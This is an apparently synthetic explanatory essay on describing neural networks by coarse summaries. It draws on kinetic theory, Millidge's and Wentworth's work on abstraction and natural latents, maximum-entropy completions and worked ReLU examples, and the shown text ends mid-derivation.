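# Describing large AI systems by coarse summaries: how to build such a description and how to judge it

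## What it means to describe a large system by a few summary numbers

A coarse description of a large system replaces the full account of its parts with a few quantities computed from them. Pressure and temperature, for example, describe a gas without specifying what each molecule is doing. Inflation and unemployment similarly summarize an economy. Physicists have long studied when such descriptions give correct answers and how large their errors can be. AI researchers now want something similar for artificial neural networks, the programs behind current AI systems, which can have billions or trillions of adjustable numbers. *Dynamical coarse-graining of neural-network training* (2026), for example, is about whether a few large-scale quantities could predict how a network of that size changes as it learns.

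### A box of gas

A breath of air is about half a litre of gas. *The Kinetic Theory of Gases*, a chapter of an open physics textbook from UCF Pressbooks, calculates that this volume contains 1.34 × 10²² molecules at 0 °C and atmospheric pressure. A full description of the gas, treating each molecule as a point, needs three numbers for each molecule's position and three for its momentum, or about 8 × 10²² numbers in total. One can instead summarize the gas by its pressure $p$, volume $V$, temperature $T$ and number of molecules $N$. Only three of these are needed, because the fourth follows from the ideal gas law, $pV = NkT$, where $k$ is a fixed constant.

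It is less surprising that so few numbers are enough once one sees where pressure comes from. Take a box of length $l$ and a molecule of mass $m$ that moves towards an end wall at speed $v_x$. It bounces off, which changes its momentum by $2mv_x$, and it returns to the same wall after a time $2l/v_x$. Its average force on the wall is therefore $mv_x^2/l$. Add up the forces from all $N$ molecules, divide by the area of the wall, and the result is

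$$p = \frac{N m \overline{v_x^2}}{V} = \frac{N m \overline{v^2}}{3V},$$

where the bar means an average over the molecules and the 3 appears because they move in all three directions alike. The velocities enter only through one average. Slow one molecule down, speed another up to compensate, and the pressure stays where it was. Temperature is the same average in other units: as UCF Pressbooks' *Temperature, Kinetic Theory, and the Gas Laws* goes on to derive, the mean kinetic energy of a molecule is $\frac{3}{2}kT$.

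A few summary numbers are enough to answer some questions about a gas. For example, a bicycle tyre at 7.00 × 10⁵ pascals warms in the sun from 18 °C to 35 °C, or from 291 to 308 kelvin. If its volume stays the same and no air escapes, the pressure rises in proportion to the absolute temperature and reaches 7.41 × 10⁵ pascals. But the pressure, volume, temperature and amount of gas are not enough to work out where a particular molecule is, or which way the next few collisions will knock a pollen grain floating in the gas.

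Very little helium is left in Earth's atmosphere, although the average speed of its atoms would lead us to expect it to stay. An atom near the top of the atmosphere needs a speed of 11.1 km/s to escape. At 250 kelvin, the textbook's round figure for the atmosphere, a helium atom typically moves at about 1.25 km/s, a ninth of that. But at any moment a few atoms move far faster than the rest, and given enough time, nearly all the helium escapes this way.

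The average is not always enough to describe a set of values. The *mean* is the sum of the values divided by how many there are, and the *variance* is their mean squared distance from the mean. If a thousand atoms all move at 500 m/s, their speeds have variance zero. If five hundred are at rest and five hundred move at 1,000 m/s, the mean is the same but the variance is 250,000. A *probability distribution* gives the probability of every possible value, including the rare ones far from the mean. In a gas that has settled down, the speeds follow the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution, which the temperature and the mass of a molecule determine completely. Temperature can therefore answer the helium question, but only if we assume that the gas has settled down, because temperature alone does not determine how the speeds are distributed.

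### Terms

The full list of positions and momenta is a *low-level model*, the detailed description of a system. Pressure, volume, temperature and number of molecules form a *summary*, a small set of numbers or labels computed from the detailed state. A summary and the rules for using it, such as the gas law, make up a *high-level model*, which people use in place of the low-level one. A *query* is a question they want the high-level model to answer, such as what the tyre's pressure is at 35 °C.

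An *abstraction* is a summary together with the set of queries it is meant to answer. The definition includes the queries because we can't judge whether pressure and temperature describe a gas well without knowing what the description is for. *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Abstraction* (Millidge, 2021) also includes the queries in its definition, as do John Wentworth's posts on abstraction, in which the high-level model keeps only the information relevant to the queries. The *leak* is the difference between the true answer to a query and the answer from the summary alone. The term comes from a saying among programmers that all abstractions leak.

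Some queries concern an *intervention*, which means setting part of the system to a chosen value rather than only observing it. The needle of a thermometer shows how warm a gas is, but pushing the needle up by hand does not warm the gas. A model can therefore be right about which quantities vary together and still mispredict the effect of an intervention.

When the answer to a query is a probability distribution, measuring the leak requires some way to compare two distributions. Millidge mostly uses the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is the average, over outcomes drawn from the true distribution $P$, of the logarithm of $P$'s probability divided by that of the approximation $Q$:

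$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

The divergence is zero when $P$ and $Q$ agree, and it grows when $Q$ gives too little probability to things that do happen. Suppose the truth $P$ is a fair coin and the summary $Q$ gives heads a probability of 3/4. The divergence is then $\frac12 \log\frac{1/2}{3/4} + \frac12 \log\frac{1/2}{1/4}$, about 0.14 with natural logarithms. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ gives about 0.13, so the divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. If $Q$ gives zero probability to something that can happen, the divergence is infinite.

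### Why most details can drop out

In *Macroscopic Prediction* (1985), the physicist E. T. Jaynes explained why good summaries should exist, with an argument he considered nearly trivial but missing from the literature. If an experimenter fills the box with gas again tomorrow, to the same pressure and temperature, the gas will behave as it did today, although the molecules are all in different places. Any details the experimenter didn't reproduce can't have mattered to the result that stayed the same. Millidge opens with this passage and argues in the other direction that if nearly all the details are irrelevant to some large-scale behaviour, then the quantities that describe the behaviour are a good abstraction of the details.

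Jaynes had also proposed, in *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics* (1957), what to assume about the details that a summary leaves open. He recommended the distribution that is "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information", meaning the one with the highest entropy (a measure of uncertainty) among those that fit what is known. For a gas of known average energy, this is the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution, which is the assumption needed to answer the helium question.

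The principle about reproducibility is limited because what counts as irrelevant depends on what the experimenter controls. In *Clearing Up Mysteries*, Jaynes (1989) imagines that Mr A describes a system by a certain set of variables and Mr B knows of one more. By manipulating the extra variable, Mr B can reliably produce changes that look to Mr A like violations of the second law of thermodynamics. The same paper gives an example from biology. A heat engine needs a temperature difference to do work, so a muscle at a uniform 310 kelvin should not be able to run as one. Jaynes's tentative explanation is that the energy from each molecule of the cell's fuel is briefly held in a single molecular vibration, at an effective temperature of about 5,000 kelvin, and the muscle captures it before it spreads. A thermometer thousands of times larger than those molecules still correctly registers 310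 kelvin, but that reading is useless for working out the muscle's efficiency.

Jaynes concluded that entropy measures an observer's ignorance and that the choice of variables is ours. Shalizi and Moore, in *What Is a Macrostate?*, accept that observers choose the variables they start from, but find the claim about ignorance absurd because it seems to imply that an ice cube melts when someone becomes sufficiently ignorant of it. In their view, once the variables are chosen, whether they are enough to predict their own future is a fact about the system. This seems right, and it also applies to neural networks. Researchers may summarise a network however they like, but whether the summary works depends on the network.

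### What a neural network is

A neural network is a long arithmetical formula with adjustable numbers in it. Its basic unit, the neuron, multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a *weight*, adds up the results, usually plus a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice is the *ReLU* (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the neuron's *activation* on that input. Neurons are arranged in *layers*, and each layer takes the previous layer's activations as its inputs. *Training* starts from random weights and changes them in small steps that make the outputs on example data less wrong. Nobody writes the weights by hand or decides in advance what a given neuron is for.

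A layer of 1,000 neurons that feeds another layer of 1,000 already has a million weights. But size is only part of the problem, because a list of weights is hard to read even when it is short. Take a network with one input $x$, two ReLU neurons with weights 2 and −3, and an output that adds half of the first activation to a third of the second:

$$\tfrac12\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x) + \tfrac13\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-3x).$$

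For $x = 4$ the activations are 8 and 0, and the output is 4. For $x = -4$ they are 0 and 12, and the output is again 4. The network computes the absolute value of $x$. Few people would guess this from the list 2, −3, ½, ⅓. Infinitely many other lists, such as 5, −7, ⅕, ⅐, give the same function.

The low-level model of a network, unlike that of a gas, is fully available, since anyone with the file can read every weight and record every activation. Summaries may still be useful, even to someone with enough computing power to use all of this detail. Robertson (2018), in *Asymmetry, Abstraction, and Autonomy*, argues that even a computer that could solve the equations for some 10²³ gas particles would not make the coarse theory superfluous, because the regularities in the gas's behaviour would be lost in the detail. Robertson also argues that imprecise instruments are not the reason physicists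 average, and that better microscopes would probably not change which averages they take.

The comparison with a gas is imperfect. Averages work well for a gas in large part because molecules of one kind are interchangeable and collisions keep mixing them. Training adjusts particular weights until they do particular jobs, so an average over many neurons could hide the differences that matter. (An untrained network with random weights is much more like a gas.) Jaynes's principle does not help directly either. Copying the file reproduces every weight, so the copy's identical behaviour does not show that any weight is irrelevant. One would have to vary the weights, perhaps by retraining from other random starting points, and see which behaviour recurs.

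### Averaging details and leaving out something real

*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) defines *coarse-graining* as grouping together the detailed states that share some large-scale property, such as all the arrangements of molecules with the same temperature and pressure. The resulting description is less detailed but still true. For example, "computes the absolute value" is a coarse-graining because it covers every list of weights that computes that function.

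*Idealising* means leaving out something real that has an effect, which makes the description strictly false. The standard example is the frictionless plane. A block on a 30-degree slope with a friction coefficient of 0.05 accelerates at about 4.5 m/s², compared with 4.9 m/s² without friction. That is close enough for many purposes, so Millidge counts the frictionless plane as a good abstraction for queries that friction hardly affects, even though it is not just a coarse-graining. But on a 2-degree slope, the same friction would hold in place a block that would otherwise slide.

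Robertson tells the two apart by putting the omitted details back. Adding friction to the frictionless plane gives a better version of the same model. Adding the molecules' positions and velocities to a coarse description of a gas gives the low-level model again, and the useful large-scale equations are lost.

Real models tend to mix coarse-graining with idealisation. The ideal gas law coarse-grains by averaging over velocities. It also idealises by ignoring the forces between molecules except when they collide, an assumption that fails for a gas close to turning liquid. Sánchez-Dorado (2025), in *Abstraction as Strategy for Worldmaking*, doubts that the two can be cleanly separated in practice. Her example is Marie Tharp's 1950s map of the Atlantic floor. Because Tharp left out the water, she had to invent the shadows that the undersea mountains would cast. In a neural network, replacing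 a thousand activations by their mean is coarse-graining. Treating them as statistically independent when they are not is an idealisation. This is easy to do without noticing, because getting from a mean back to a distribution takes some assumption of this sort.

### Predicting the behaviour and matching the mechanism

A description can make no false predictions about a network's outputs and still be wrong about how the network works. For example, one description of the small network above says that it squares the input and takes the square root. Another says that one part passes on positive inputs, a second part passes on negative inputs with the sign flipped, and the output is the sum. Both give the right output for every possible $x$, so testing more inputs can't tell them apart. But the network never computes $x^2$, so only the description with two parts is *faithful*, meaning that it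 matches how the network produces its behaviour as well as the behaviour itself.

An intervention shows the difference between the two descriptions. If we force the first neuron's activation to zero, the network returns 0 for $x = 4$ and still returns 4 for $x = -4$. This follows from the two-part description, because the intervention removes the part for positive inputs. The square-root description has no step that corresponds to the neuron, so it gives no prediction. *Theories and Tools for Mechanistic Interpretability via Causal Abstraction*, a talk on finding out what happens inside networks, proposes the same kind of test at full scale, in which researchers state a simple hypothesis about how the network solves a task, intervene on the hypothesis and on the network in corresponding ways, and compare the results.

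Faithfulness and correct prediction are each easy to achieve alone. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that any circuit (a part of a network that carries out some task) is trivially an interpretation of itself, "albeit this is not very useful". Shalizi and Moore note that one can lump all the states of a system into a single state and predict, with no risk of error, that the system will still be in it tomorrow.

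A description that predicts the tyre pressure is enough for a bicycle's owner. We may want more than prediction from a description of a trained network, because nobody can try every input, and a description that fits all the inputs tried so far may fit for the wrong reason. For example, "returns its input unchanged" is correct for the small network on every positive number but fails on negative numbers.

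## Choosing the questions the description must answer

A street map of New York leaves out potholes, street widths and water mains. It is a good description of the city for someone walking from Times Square to Central Park, but a poor one for a plumber. The map example comes from John Wentworth's post *What is Abstraction?*, which recommends choosing the queries first and then working out what the summary has to contain.

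### Building the summary from the queries

A high-level model can be built from a low-level model $M_L$ and a set of queries $Q$. Each query is a statement that may be true or false, such as "the Met is less than a mile from the Hudson", and the low-level model assigns it a probability. The smallest high-level model that answers all the queries keeps only these probabilities, $P[Q \mid M_L]$.

Ten coins lying on a table can show heads and tails in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 arrangements. Suppose the only query is whether a coin picked at random will show heads. If $k$ coins show heads, the probability is $k/10$, so the summary only needs the number of heads, which has 11 possible values. It treats all 252 arrangements with five heads as the same. If we add the query of whether the third coin shows heads, the summary must also record that coin, which gives it 20 possible values. If we add the same query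 for every coin, the summary must record the full arrangement.

High-level models in use rarely contain so little information. A paper map also contains the positions of all the atoms in the paper. The recipe doesn't account for how much computation is needed, either. A reader of the post asked whether an encrypted summary would still count as an abstraction, and Wentworth replied that the posts generally assume unlimited computing power. This assumption matters a lot for neural networks. The pixels of a photograph already determine whether it shows a cat, so by this measure a network that recognises cats adds no information.

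### Picking the queries afterwards

The post also treats the sentence "I am going to play tennis" as a summary of the complete physical state of Wentworth and the surrounding world. The queries this sentence answers are hard to list, but they include whether Wentworth will hold a racket in the next hour and whether Wentworth will answer the phone. The best general description Wentworth could find was "everything whose probability changes when you hear the sentence".

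Wentworth admits that choosing the queries to fit the summary looks like cheating, since it would make anything an abstraction of anything. For example, the colour of one front door in Queens would be a perfect summary of New York if every query were about that door's colour.

Researchers could easily make this mistake with a neural network. They might compute a few statistics from the network, search for facts about it that the statistics predict, and then present those facts as what the summary was meant to predict. The summary could not fail this test, because the researchers chose the facts to fit it. Medical researchers guard against the same problem by registering the outcomes they will measure before a trial starts, and researchers describing a network can register their queries before they compute the statistics.

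Even queries written down in advance can be too easy. Millidge notes that if a query ignores its input and always returns the same answer, every summary is perfect for it. "Does the chatbot reply in text?" is nearly as easy. The reconstruction query, which asks for the whole detailed distribution, is at the other extreme. Millidge shows that it is the hardest query, because no answer can carry more information about a system than its full state does. The full state of ten fair coins carries 10 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a single fair toss, while the number of heads carries about 2.7 bits. Millidge also shows that maximum likelihood, the standard way of fitting a statistical model to data, amounts to searching for the best summary for the reconstruction query. Most people who want a coarse description want to answer a query between these extremes, and the definition of an abstraction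 does not help them choose one.

### Keeping what reaches far away

Wentworth's proposed cure is to replace the hand-picked list of queries with a general rule, which is to keep whatever is relevant to things far away. Let $X$ be the part of the system we want to summarise and $f(X)$ its summary. We mark some variables as being near $X$, and for every $Y$ outside that neighbourhood we require

$$P[Y \mid X] = P[Y \mid f(X)].$$

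Someone who knows only $f(X)$ can then predict $Y$ as well as someone who knows all of $X$.

Wentworth's standard example is a computer adding 4 and 3. The chip represents the numbers as patterns of voltages that are never exactly the same twice. But a logic gate treats both 0.01 and 0.02 volts as a zero, so the difference disappears at the next gate. A few microns away, the exact voltages no longer matter, and only the answer, 7, affects the screen. Here $X$ is the voltages, $f(X)$ is the binary digits they stand for, and $Y$ is the screen. Very occasionally, noise flips a digit, and then the exact voltages can affect the screen.

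Millidge models the world as a causal graph, with arrows from causes to effects, to explain why so little information usually gets through. Distance in this graph is the length of the path between two things. At each step other influences mix in and blur the signal, until only a few aggregate quantities remain, such as total energy. This happens even without real randomness, because an observer's small uncertainties about many interacting parts grow in the same way. What remains depends on the distance. A scientist next to a box of gas still needs its average energy, but for an observer in a distant galaxy the box is irrelevant, and a few facts such as the mass and brightness of the Milky Way are enough.

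The summary can be very small. Wentworth's Topos Institute slides, *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, split the shared variation among the variables in a numerical example into independent patterns. The first four patterns have strengths of about 598,000, 121, 0.19 and 0.001, so a single number captures nearly all of the shared variation.

This rule is an improvement because it includes every question about anything outside the neighbourhood, so nobody can shrink the list of queries to suit the summary. But somebody still has to decide where the neighbourhood ends, and it is easy to get this wrong. For example, attackers have recovered secret keys from chips by measuring their power consumption, which depends on electrical details that the binary digits leave out. The designers had wrongly assumed that the power supply was outside the circuit's neighbourhood.

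### Natural abstractions

*What is Abstraction?* also conjectures that "natural abstractions" exist, meaning large sets of queries that can all be answered with roughly the same information. The best example is a gas, where a few large-scale facts about the starting conditions are enough to predict almost any later large-scale measurement. Wentworth regards this as a property of the gas itself, not of the person asking.

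A reader objected that even a seemingly worthless category can be useful, and invented an example: the DNA sequences that a certain scrambling function (a hash) turns into a prime number. This category would be useful to anyone who cared about those sequences, or if somebody had connected a detector for them to something important. Wentworth agreed, but answered that very few goals need this category, while a great many need DNA written as a string of four letters, so on this view naturalness is a matter of degree.

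The stronger *natural abstraction hypothesis*, from the Topos Institute slides, is that most human concepts are natural in this sense and that a wide range of minds and machines arrive at approximately the same ones. If it is true, a description of a neural network in human concepts has a good chance of matching something inside the network. The hypothesis is empirical, and the theorems below do not establish it.

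### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turn the idea into mathematics. A *latent* is a variable that nobody observes directly but that a model uses to explain what they do observe, such as the bias of a coin. Suppose we observe two parts of a system, $X_1$ and $X_2$. A latent $\Lambda$ is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

- *Mediation:* $P[X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda] = P[X_1 \mid \Lambda]\,P[X_2 \mid \Lambda]$. For someone who knows $\Lambda$, neither part gives any further information about the other.
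- *Redundancy:* $\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$ for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$. Either part alone is enough to work out $\Lambda$.

For example, suppose someone tosses a coin to choose red or black, then draws one card of that colour from each of two packs. The colour is a natural latent because each card shows it and, once we know it, the two cards are independent. The colour together with the first card's rank also mediates, but it isn't redundant, because the second card doesn't show the first card's rank. In Wentworth and Lorell's example of a gas at equilibrium, temperature is approximately a natural latent, because any sizeable chunk of the gas reveals it and well-separated chunks are independent given the temperature.

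Their main theorem is that any latent that mediates determines any latent that is redundant. Suppose $\Lambda$ mediates, and $\Lambda'$ can be worked out from either part. Given $\Lambda$, the two parts share no information. But both parts contain $\Lambda'$, so if $\Lambda$ left any uncertainty about $\Lambda'$, they would still share some. So $\Lambda$ must determine $\Lambda'$. (*Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives a short algebraic proof.) In the card example, any full explanation of why the two cards match has to include the colour.

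The theorem also holds approximately. Take a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and flip it in two batches of 1,000. The bias mediates exactly. Whether the first batch had more heads than tails is nearly redundant, since the second batch almost always gives the same answer. Given the second batch, the average uncertainty left is 0.058 bits. The theorem bounds the error by the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error, so someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often. The actual figure is about 0.04 bits, so the bound is loose, and it gets looser as the number of parts grows. Wentworth and Lorell advise treating 1,000 rolls of a die as two parts of 500 instead of 1,000 parts of one.

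The goal is to translate between different ways of seeing the world. Suppose Alice and Bob, who could be a researcher and a neural network, make the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$, but each explains the connection with a different latent. Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever his is, exactly when hers is natural. If it is natural, this follows directly from the main theorem. For the converse, Bob could use $X_1$ or $X_2$ itself as his latent, since each trivially mediates between the two. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of $X_1$ alone and also of $X_2$ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

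### Problems with natural latents

An exact natural latent exists only when some quantity always has the same value in both parts and accounts for everything that connects them. Many systems have no such quantity. Two fair coins that agree 90% of the time are an example. All four outcomes can occur, so we can work out only a constant with certainty from either coin alone, and a constant does not explain why the coins agree. Using a constant as the latent gives a mediation error of 0.53 bits, and using the first coin gives a redundancy error of 0.47 bits.

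Wentworth and Lorell's translation result also needs Alice and Bob to make exactly the same predictions. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, also by Wentworth and Lorell, shows that translation can fail when the predictions differ slightly. In one example, a channel carries a million random bits. Alice is almost sure that the output copies the input, Bob is almost sure that the two are unrelated, and each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions is only about 50 bits in either direction. Yet Alice's natural latent is the entire message and Bob's is empty, and each meets the conditions to within about a billionth of a bit. Constructing the latents in a particular way restores some guarantee, but the guarantee's error bound grows with the number of variables.

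Some readers doubted that this is a flaw, since one decisive experiment can rightly change how scientists divide up a system. That is fair, but the guarantee still doesn't hold for people studying neural networks, because no researcher predicts text in exactly the way a language model does.

A looser definition requires only that someone who has seen one part learns nothing more about the latent from the other, even if neither part reveals the latent completely. This version is easier to test for in data. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* was an attempt to prove that whenever a latent of the looser kind exists, so does one of the strict kind, with a comparable error. One step of the proof was invalid, and a new proof followed in August 2026.

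The objection I find hardest to answer concerns how we divide the system into parts. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a line. We can tell which side from either particle's position, so the information about the side is redundant. But physicists could just as well describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles. Then we can tell the side only from the centre of mass, so the redundancy is gone, although the particles haven't changed. Wentworth replies that physical space gives us a strongly preferred way to divide things up, because influences travel locally. This is plausible for particles but much less so for neural networks.

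### What "far away" could mean inside a neural network

Depth is the obvious candidate for a measure of distance within a network. By that measure, a neuron in layer 2 is far from one in layer 40, and some details do disappear between them. A ReLU turns both −4 and −400 into zero, and the small absolute-value network described earlier gives the same output for 4 and −4, so a later layer that receives only that output can't recover the sign of the input.

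But depth is a poor measure of distance in a *transformer*, the design behind most current language models. Each layer adds its result to a running total that all later layers receive, so layer 2 can affect layer 40 directly. Training can also preserve useful details. For example, a language model can copy a phone number from the first page of a document to the last, through all of its layers, while a comparable number of collisions in a gas would erase anything that specific.

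The problem of the two particles comes up again when we divide a layer into parts. If a layer passes its activations to the next through weights alone, with no ReLU in between, we can rotate the activations and undo the rotation in the weights without changing any output. After the rotation, a single activation may carry information that several carried redundantly before.

It seems safer to define distance by what we want to predict. One could take $X$ to be the activations of a layer and $Y$ the network's final outputs on inputs from a stated source, and keep only the information in $X$ that $Y$ depends on. The network itself contains no noise, but not knowing which input will arrive next creates enough uncertainty for Millidge's argument. One could also measure distance in training time, and look for quantities that last while the rest of the network changes. In either case, researchers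 have to choose and state what "far away" means, so they still have to choose queries even with the general rule.

### Queries for an AI system

For an AI system, most queries of practical interest fall under four headings:

- *Average behaviour.* What fraction of tax questions does the system answer correctly? The query must also specify where the questions come from.
- *Rare behaviour.* How often does it delete files that the user wanted to keep? Once in a million tasks may be too often.
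- *Behaviour on new inputs.* What does it do with documents in a language, or of a length, that nobody used when building the summary?
- *Behaviour after an internal change.* What happens to the outputs if someone sets a group of neurons to zero, or trains the system further? Answering this takes tests by intervention.

It is best to report the error for each type of query separately. Millidge's overall score for an abstraction averages the leak over all queries, weighted by their probability, so a rarely asked query hardly affects the score however badly the summary answers it.

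A summary that describes average behaviour perfectly can be almost useless for predicting rare behaviour. Suppose a network steers a car by producing small corrections, in degrees, and we summarise them by their mean, 0, and their variance, 1. From this summary we can calculate the average correction and the average squared correction exactly. But suppose we want to know how often the car leaves its lane, which happens when a correction is 6 degrees or more. If the corrections follow a normal distribution, which adds the fewest assumptions to this mean and variance, a correction that large occurs about once in a billion.

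But a different network could produce a correction of −1/6 of a degree on 36 of every 37 inputs and 6 degrees on the other. Its corrections also have mean 0 and variance 1, and they take the car out of its lane once in every 37. No distribution with this mean and variance reaches 6 degrees more often, so from the summary alone we can conclude only that the rate is at most 1 in 37. If the question about lane departures had been on the list from the start, the summary could have included the fraction of corrections that reach 6 degrees, which we cannot recover afterwards from the mean and variance.

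## Choosing the summary and measuring what it gets wrong

The estimate that the car leaves its lane once in a billion corrections took two steps. We summarised the corrections by their mean and variance, then assumed a normal distribution for everything those two numbers leave open. Millidge turns this into a general procedure that ends with a score for the summary:

1. Compute the summary $a$ from the system.
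2. Fill in the missing detail with the *maximum-entropy completion* $m(a)$, which is Jaynes's least committal distribution for what the summary leaves open.
3. Put each query $Q$ to the real system, whose states follow the distribution $p(x)$, and to the completion.
4. Measure how far apart the two answers are, and average over the queries, weighting each by the probability $p(Q)$ that someone asks it.

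As a formula, the score is

$$\mathcal{L}(a) = \sum_Q p(Q)\, D\big[\,Q(p(x)) \,\|\, Q(m(a))\,\big],$$

where $D$ is usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Each divergence in the sum is the leak for one query.

To find the completion, we have to know what the numbers in $a$ stand for. "0 and 1" could be a mean and a variance, or a smallest and a largest value. Millidge's formula for $m(a)$ leaves this to the surrounding text. In the usual case, each number $a_i$ is the average of some function $f_i(x)$. The completion is then the distribution $q$ with the highest entropy, $H[q] = -\int q(x) \ln q(x)\,dx$, among those that give every $f_i$ the right average. If there is one, it normally has the form

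$$q(x) = \frac{1}{Z} \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i f_i(x)\Big),$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one and the constants $\lambda_i$ make the averages come out right. Distributions of this form, with the same functions but different constants, are an example of what statisticians call an *exponential family*.

### From a mean and a variance to a normal distribution

Suppose we know the mean $\mu$ and the variance $\sigma^2$. Lagrange's method for maximising a quantity under constraints is to subtract each constraint, multiplied by an unknown constant, and set the derivative to zero. Here the quantity is

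$$-\int q \ln q\,dx \;-\; \lambda_0\Big(\int q\,dx - 1\Big) \;-\; \lambda_1\Big(\int q\,(x-\mu)^2 dx - \sigma^2\Big).$$

Its derivative with respect to $q(x)$ has to vanish at every $x$, which gives

$$-\ln q(x) - 1 - \lambda_0 - \lambda_1 (x-\mu)^2 = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q(x) = e^{-1-\lambda_0}\, e^{-\lambda_1 (x-\mu)^2}.$$

The area under $e^{-\lambda_1 (x-\mu)^2}$ is $\sqrt{\pi/\lambda_1}$, so the factor in front must be $\sqrt{\lambda_1/\pi}$. The average of $(x-\mu)^2$ is then $1/(2\lambda_1)$, which must equal $\sigma^2$, so $\lambda_1 = 1/(2\sigma^2)$. The result is the normal, or Gaussian, distribution:

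$$g(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi\sigma^2}}\, e^{-(x-\mu)^2/2\sigma^2}.$$

Its mean is already $\mu$, so the mean needs no constraint of its own.

To prove that $g$ maximizes entropy, which the zero derivative alone doesn't show, take any other distribution $q$ with the same mean and variance. The logarithm of $g$ is a constant minus a multiple of $(x-\mu)^2$, so it has the same average under $q$ as under $g$. The divergence of $q$ from $g$ is therefore $D_{KL}(q \,\|\, g) = H[g] - H[q]$. Since a divergence is never negative, $g$ has the higher entropy.

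### A neuron with two possible inputs

Suppose the number that enters a neuron's ReLU is +1 or −1 with equal chance. Its mean is 0 and its variance is 1, so the completion is the normal distribution with that mean and variance. Three queries give very different results:

| Query | Real neuron | Completion | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the input above 0? | yes, with probability 0.5 | yes, with probability 0.5 | none |
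| What is the mean ReLU output? | 0.5 | 0.399 | 0.101 |
| Is the input's size above 0.5? | yes, with certainty | yes, with probability 0.617 | 0.48 nats |

The real mean output is 0.5 because the ReLU returns 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. The completion's mean output is $\int_0^\infty x\,g(x)\,dx = 1/\sqrt{2\pi} \approx 0.399$. The leak for the question about size is $\ln(1/0.617) \approx 0.48$ nats, where a nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms.

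If people ask the two yes-or-no questions equally often, the average leak is 0.24 nats. The error in the mean output is a difference between two numbers, so we would have to choose how to convert it to nats before adding it to the score. We could instead ask for the whole distribution of ReLU outputs, but then the leak would be infinite, because the completion gives zero probability to an output of exactly 1.

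Adding the average of $x^4$ to the summary fixes all of this. That average is 1 for the real neuron and 3 for the completion. The variance of $x^2$ is the average of $x^4$ minus the square of the average of $x^2$, so with the new number it must be $1 - 1 = 0$. This means $x^2$ is always 1, and since the mean is 0, the input must be +1 or −1 with equal chance. No other distribution fits the summary, so every leak closes. The fix also works with some noise. If the average of $x^4$ were 1.01, the input would still have a size above 0.5 at least 98% of the time under any distribution that fits.

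If the mean output were the only query, the mean of $|x|$ would be a better number to keep alongside the mean of $x$. The ReLU of $x$ equals $(x + |x|)/2$, so these two means give the exact mean output for every distribution.

The normal completion does badly here because the input depends on a single coin toss. If the neuron instead added up 100 independent inputs of +0.1 or −0.1, the mean and variance would still be 0 and 1, but the mean output would be 0.398 and the probability of a size above 0.5 would be 0.617, both within about 0.001 of the completion's answers. Millidge relies on this blurring of many influences, which here leaves a nearly normal distribution. Such blurring is more plausible for an untrained neuron than for one that training has turned into a detector for a single feature.

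### Learning the summary

We could repair the neuron's summary by hand because we knew what was wrong with it. For larger systems, Millidge proposes *gradient descent*, the method used to train neural networks. Each step calculates how a small change in each adjustable number would affect the score, then changes all the numbers slightly to lower the score. The adjustable numbers can be the summary itself, if one summary covers the whole dataset. They can also be the weights of a small network that computes a new summary for each state, such as ten numbers for each image.

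Lowering the leak can make the summary less accurate. Suppose gradient descent adjusts the neuron's two numbers, starting from mean 0 and variance 1, and the only query is whether the input's size is above 0.5. Under a normal distribution with variance 100, the answer is yes with probability 0.96, and the leak is 0.04 nats. Higher variances leak even less, so gradient descent would keep raising the summary's variance, although the real variance is 1. Adding the query about mean output would stop this, because a variance of 100 gives a mean output of about 4. A safer approach is to let learning choose which functions of the state to average, but always compute the averages from the real system.

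Gradient descent doesn't choose how many numbers the summary contains. Millidge suggests fitting a summary of each size and comparing them with standard statistical tools such as Bayes factors, which compare how probable different models make the observed data. The score on the training data isn't enough to choose the size, because training can leave an extra number unused, so the best achievable score never gets worse as the summary grows.

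When summaries are chosen by hand, adding a true fact can make an answer worse. For example, suppose a four-sided die lands on 1 a quarter of the time, on 2 three quarters of the time, and never on 3 or 4. With an empty summary, the completion gives each side a probability of 1/4, which happens to be right for side 1. Adding the fact that the die never lands on 3 or 4 changes the probability of side 1 to 1/2, and the leak for that query rises from 0 to 0.13 nats. But the leak for the reconstruction query, which asks for the whole distribution, falls from 0.82 to 0.13 nats. No other query can leak more than the reconstruction query, so the extra fact lowers the limit on the leak for every query, even though it makes the answer for side 1 worse.

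Filling in the details for every new question would defeat much of the purpose of a summary. Millidge therefore suggests learning a shortcut, a function that goes straight from the summary to the answer. The shortcut learns to match the completion's answers during training, and afterwards it works without a completion. For the mean ReLU output of an input with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$, the shortcut is $0.399\,\sigma$. It also reproduces the completion's mistakes, so for the two-valued neuron it still gives 0.399 instead of 0.5.

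### Maximum likelihood as a special case

A short calculation shows why the reconstruction query leads to maximum likelihood. Suppose we have observations $x_1, \dots, x_N$. Let $\hat p$ be the distribution that gives each of them probability $1/N$, and let $m_a(x)$ be the probability that the completion gives to $x$. Then

$$D_{KL}(\hat p \,\|\, m_a) = -H[\hat p] - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \ln m_a(x_i).$$

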